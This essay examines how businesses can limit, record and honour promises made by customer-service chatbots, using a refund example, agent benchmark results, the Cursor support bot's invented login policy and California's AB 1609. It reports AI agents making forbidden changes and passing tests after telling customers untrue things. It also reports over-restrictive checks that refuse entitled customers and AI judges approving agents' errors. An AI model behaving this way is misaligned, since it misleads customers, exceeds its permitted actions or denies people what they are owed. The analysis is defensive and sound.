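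A reasonable limit on liability is easier to defend when a single wrong answer could cost a customer $50,000. It is also easier to defend for a free general-purpose assistant, because the provider may earn nothing from a particular user and can't know whether he will use the answer to settle a bet or to plan his business.

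## Limiting, recording and honouring commitments

A business that doesn't want to rely on disclaimers can limit what its assistant is able to promise. The assistant explains the rules and collects the details, while a separate program grants refunds, discounts and credits. Customers may get fewer promises, but the business is much more likely to keep them.

### Explaining a policy and issuing a promise

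The model should base its answers on a current source. Before the furniture shop's bot answers a question about refunds, the shop's software can look up the current policy and give it to the model, with an instruction to pass the customer to an employee if the policy doesn't cover the question. This makes the model less likely to invent rules, but it can still misread the policy. In *Moffatt*, the chatbot's reply contradicted the page it linked to.

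For that reason, the model shouldn't be able to pay out money or issue a discount code by itself. It should only be able to send a request to a program that checks whether the customer is eligible, whether the amount is within the limit and whether the deadline has passed. These checks are ordinary code, so an employee can read them, and the same request on the same facts always gets the same answer.

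*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service assistants in a similar arrangement. The model prepares a draft, such as a card payment dispute, and asks the customer to confirm the details. The surrounding software submits the draft only if it matches what the customer confirmed.

The same division works for promises that don't involve refunds. The shop owner's assistant could be allowed to write "I'll send the report by nine" only after a scheduler returns a task number. The laptop buyer could give her shopping agent a payment card with a total limit of $500. The card would block a $560 laptop, but not the first two payments for the service plan. If it declined the third payment, she might still owe it.

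### A $75 refund

Suppose the furniture shop delivers a $900 sofa on 28 November. On 3 December the customer tells the shop's bot that one leg is scratched. She wants to keep the sofa and asks for $75 back. The shop could handle this in five steps:

1. The model reads the current damage policy and explains that the shop gives partial refunds of up to $100 for minor damage reported within 14 days of delivery.
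2. It asks for a photo and sends the program a request for $75.
3. The program checks that the order belongs to the customer who has signed in, that she reported the damage in time, that the shop hasn't already refunded her for it and that $75 is within the limit.
4. The program displays an offer in a box whose text the model can't change.
5. The customer presses "accept". The program creates the payment, updates the record and emails her a copy.

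Code can't easily decide whether a scratch is minor. The shop might let the model judge the photo, since a mistake costs at most $100, and have an employee look at anything more expensive.

The finished record would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | R-20418 | A refund that exists only in a chat, like the passenger's $420 | The model could invent a number, so the customer needs a page where she can check it |
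| Amount and purpose | $75 to the original card for a scratched leg | A promise too vague to enforce | She may find worse damage later |
| Policy version | Damage policy 12, in force since 1 November | An argument about which rules applied | Version 12 may itself contain a mistake |
| Expiry date | Open for acceptance until 17 December | Doubt about whether the offer ended with the chat | Staff may wrongly treat an accepted refund as expired |
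| Copy to the customer | Emailed on 3 December | Dependence on a screenshot or the shop's transcript | The shop may have an old address |
| Entry for later sessions | Accepted; payment due by 10 December | A new session that denies the refund | The software has to find the entry and give it to the model |

The expiry date applies only to the offer, so once the customer has accepted, the shop owes her $75. The offer could also state that she accepts the money in settlement of her complaint about the scratch, which would remove any doubt about consideration.

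The largest remaining problem is that the model can still write "I've approved $200" in an ordinary reply. The shop could announce that only offers in the box count, but a court may well refuse to let a business disown its chatbot's promises that way. It is safer for the software to check each reply before the customer sees it, and hold back any that contains an amount of money or a word such as "approved" without a matching record. Like the one-word filter the beauty clinic added in the Hamm case, this check would miss other wordings, such as "don't worry, you won't be out of pocket".

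A record also can't reveal a wrongful refusal. If the model tells the customer that scratches don't qualify, it never sends a request, and the program has nothing to check. The shop would have to read a sample of chats to find such mistakes.

### What a pass means

How much a business needs these controls depends on how well assistants follow its rules without them. The usual tests come from the tau-bench family, which Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, launched in 2024. In the original version, a model acts as a support agent for a fictional shop or airline, and another program plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools to read and change a database. *CAST* (2026) counts 115 retail tasks, such as returns and address changes, and 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends these tests for measuring reliability partly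 because they include explicit rules on refunds and fees.

An agent passes a task if the database ends up in the right state. If a passenger asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, her booking must still be there at the end. The second version, tau2-bench, also requires certain statements in the conversation to be right. But these tests mainly check the database, so an agent could conceivably pass after telling a customer something untrue.

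Many results also show how often an agent passes the same task in every one of several trials. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) defines pass^k as the probability that an agent completes a task in all of *k* independent trials. The usual estimate for a task with *c* passes in *n* trials is the number of ways to choose *k* passes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* trials. An agent that passes three out of four trials scores 3/4 for *k* = 1, 3/6 for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 4. The final score is the average over all tasks.

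The table gives results published in 2026. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 come from *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), and the banking results come from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. OpenAI has since released newer models. The last column shows the four-try score a model would have if it were equally likely to pass every task.

| Test | Model | One try | All four tries | Four tries if all tasks were equally hard |
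|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4 | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 | 80% | 60% | 41% |
| Telecom | GPT-5.4 | 38% | 19% | 2% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2% |

Scores fall a good deal when the agent has to pass every time, so two customers with the same problem can get different outcomes. But the four-try scores are well above the last column, so the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. A business can look for those tasks in its own tests and have employees handle them.

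The scores depend heavily on the set-up. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on one try, far better than GPT-5.4 did on two of the three in Kang and colleagues' tests. Some of the difference may come from how much a model reasons before it replies. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, text agents reach about 85% with reasoning, and models that don't reason reach about 54%. Sierra also corrected faulty tasks in March 2026, so older results aren't fully comparable.

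The banking test is harder because the agent must find the rules in 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents every document they needed, the best one passed only about 40% of tasks. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, with 51.3%, about twice the best score when Sierra launched the test in March 2026.

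An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. Kang and colleagues separated airline tasks that required the agent to refuse something from those that required it to make a permitted change. On one try, GPT-5.4 passed 87% of the refusal tasks but only 43% of the permitted-change tasks, so it failed customers who were entitled to something more often than it gave in to those who weren't.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) looked for changes that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the airline shouldn't cancel. Without extra controls, agents made such a change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. An airline or another business with strict, complicated rules therefore can't assume its assistant will do as well as a shop's.

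Yu and colleagues also checked whether agents followed required procedures, such as giving a legally required notice or avoiding misleading promises. Across seven models and 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, agents reached the right result in 69% of runs, but did so by the right process in only 14%. An AI judge made many of these assessments, so the 14% is approximate, although a human expert who reviewed a sample agreed with 95% of the process failures it identified. None of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026, but the gap suggests that an agent can issue a correct refund after telling the customer many things the business shouldn't have said.

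### Whether separate checks work

The evidence for adding controls is mixed. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which uses fixed code to check each change before the agent makes it. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4's score for refusals rose from 87% to 97%, but its score for permitted changes fell from 43% to 21%. The airline would make fewer unauthorised promises but also turn away more passengers who were entitled to a change.

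Their own system, PolicyGuide, did better by guiding the agent before it reached the final step. A second model compares the conversation with a map of the policy and gives the agent the remaining steps, while ordinary code stores each request's progress. Refusals rose to 98% and permitted changes to 59%. On the telecom tasks, which involve long sequences of steps, the four-try score rose from 19% to 61%.

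Im's controls didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations Im examined, the controls rejected valid requests because they received a summary of the evidence that left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. The $75 program avoids this problem if it reads the order and the sign-in record itself instead of relying on the model's output.

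Checking afterwards with a second AI isn't a safe substitute. Human reviewers confirmed 11 conversations in which an agent had made a forbidden change. An AI judge that read the transcripts approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, perhaps because the conversations ended smoothly. A stronger judge approved six. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task allowed a change with whether the agent had made one. But Im's rule used the test's answer key to determine whether a change was allowed. A real shop has no such key, so it would have to write its own eligibility rules.

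Yu and colleagues found that preventing the model from submitting its own drafts barely improved the rest of its conduct. Excluding checks on the submission step, GPT-5.4 passed on both outcome and process in 20.8% of tasks when separate software submitted the drafts, and in 18.3% when the model could submit them itself. This is unsurprising, because a program that controls refunds doesn't control what the model writes about them. Such a program is still useful because it can prevent an error in what the model writes from leading to a wrong payment.

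### Promises that have already gone out

Some mistaken promises will reach customers anyway, so a business needs rules for dealing with them. If a promise is legally binding, the business must keep it or compensate the customer, whatever it costs. The rules below are mainly for the many cases where the law is unclear or the customer would never sue.

A business should normally honour small promises. If a bot wrongly offers free return shipping worth $12, paying an employee to spend half an hour reading the chat and arguing about it will probably cost more. The shop could let staff honour anything under $50 without asking a manager. Some customers might learn to try to get small mistakes out of the bot, so the shop should record each payment and look more closely at a customer's fourth claim.

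When a shop's bot makes a large promise, what the shop should do depends on whether the customer has acted on it. If she has ordered a sofa in good faith at a promised 40% discount, the shop probably has to honour the discount. If she has only received the quote, the shop should withdraw it at once and apologise. If she has already lost money because she believed the bot, it is fair for the shop to repay that loss even when it doesn't have to keep the promise.

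Quick correction matters because people act on what they are told. Suppose an airline employee notices the $420 refund message the next morning, a week before the deadline for the passenger's $300 insurance claim. If the airline corrects the message that day, the passenger can still make the claim, but if it waits two weeks, she will have missed the deadline. The airline should also search its chats for other passengers who received the same answer, since the model may well have repeated the mistake.

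A business can refuse to honour a promise that the customer knew was wrong, such as the $1 Tahoe, but it should have evidence from the conversation that the customer knew. An employee should decide whether to refuse, because the bot may agree with whichever side wrote to it last.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. Some asked customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI bot. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

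Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread among programmers and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that customers could use several machines. He apologised there and on the forum Hacker News. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which draws on a report in The Register, Anysphere refunded the developer who had raised the problem, began labelling AI-written support emails and fixed the fault that had been logging people out.

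This was a sensible response, although Goldman thought it too little, too late. Sam had announced a restriction, so the company had no promise to honour and could only withdraw the restriction. A public post did that quickly, but customers who had cancelled and stopped reading about Cursor might never see it. Anysphere could have reached them by emailing everyone who had received the same answer from Sam. Any customers who had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email would also have had a good case for a refund.

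A program that controls refunds wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because Sam didn't grant anything. A rule that the bot may describe only policies it can find in a current document would have been more useful, because no document contained the policy Sam described.

In a forum thread titled *How to get in touch with a human being at cursor?*, a customer complained of a different mistake. The customer said Sam had told them that requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 model were free and wouldn't count towards a usage limit, then apologised when that turned out to be wrong. If the account is accurate, Cursor could have honoured the statement at little cost by restoring the requests the customer had used.

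### Reaching a person in California

Customers who doubt a chatbot's promise often want to ask an employee. California's Assembly Bill 1609 will make that easier at large companies. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

The 15-minute limit requires only a good-faith effort. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, at least during its regular business hours. It must then try in good faith either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific time, within one business day, when an employee will call. Commercially reasonable measures designed to achieve this count as good faith. The company must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under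 an hour.

The statute applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States, and protects people whose account address is in California. Anysphere had about $100 million in annual revenue when Sam invented the login policy, so the statute would not cover a company of that size. Its definition of services also excludes any service with a free option and paid upgrades, which may leave out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

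There are several other exceptions:

- The 15-minute rule doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail, and companies don't have to open a channel that they didn't already offer on 1 January 2027.
- Hospitals are exempt for communications about care and billing, as are credit-reporting agencies and lines meant only for other businesses.
- Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with certain state utility rules.
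- A company isn't in breach if an emergency, a technical outage or something else beyond its control prevents it from complying.

A large company also must not present its chatbot as a human, and must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be likely to think it was human. A bot called Sam that signs its emails like an employee would probably need this disclosure.

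Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case under the statute. A customer left waiting can't sue under it, but it doesn't affect her other legal rights. An airline might argue that the statute doesn't apply to it, because federal law largely bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

Lawmakers softened the bill considerably. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier version required companies to provide a person within five minutes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported quick access because chatbots save companies money while customers lose time on problems that a person could solve in five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that the five-minute rule was too rigid. The appointment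 option answers much of that objection, but a customer may now wait until the next business day.

The call could help the passenger with the $420 message if it comes before her insurance deadline. But the statute doesn't require that the employee be able to see the earlier chat or approve a refund, so the passenger might spend the call explaining the promise from the beginning. With a reference number, the employee could find the promise in a few seconds.

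### What these controls cost

Tighter limits make an assistant less useful. A bot that must pass every exception to an employee can't settle one at night and saves less money. If employees had to take over a fifth of the chats in the earlier airline example, the monthly saving would fall from $45,000 to $35,000. Vendors' prices can also affect how willing a business is to hand customers over to employees. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for AI conversations that a human finishes.

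The best limits probably depend on how much a mistake would cost. The furniture shop can let its program grant $75 refunds at any hour, because a wrong one costs little, while a $5,000 claim can wait for an employee in the morning. Limits that are too tight also harm customers with valid claims, as ToolGuard's results show, and those customers may give up without complaining.

Recording promises reduces customers' privacy. For a later session to find the $75 refund, the shop has to store who the customer is, what she bought and what went wrong with it. She also has to sign in, since otherwise anyone who guessed a reference number could read her record. Some people would prefer to ask questions anonymously, and the shop can allow that as long as the bot only explains the rules.

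The record doesn't need to include the whole conversation. In the passenger's case, the airline could keep her hospital letter in a restricted file and store only "refund approved, $420" in the entry its chatbot reads. It can delete the entry once it has paid and the time for disputes has passed. Deleting the chat transcript early is more questionable, even if the business has a complete record of the promises its program issued. The promises most likely to cause a dispute are those the model made without the program, and they may appear only in the transcript.
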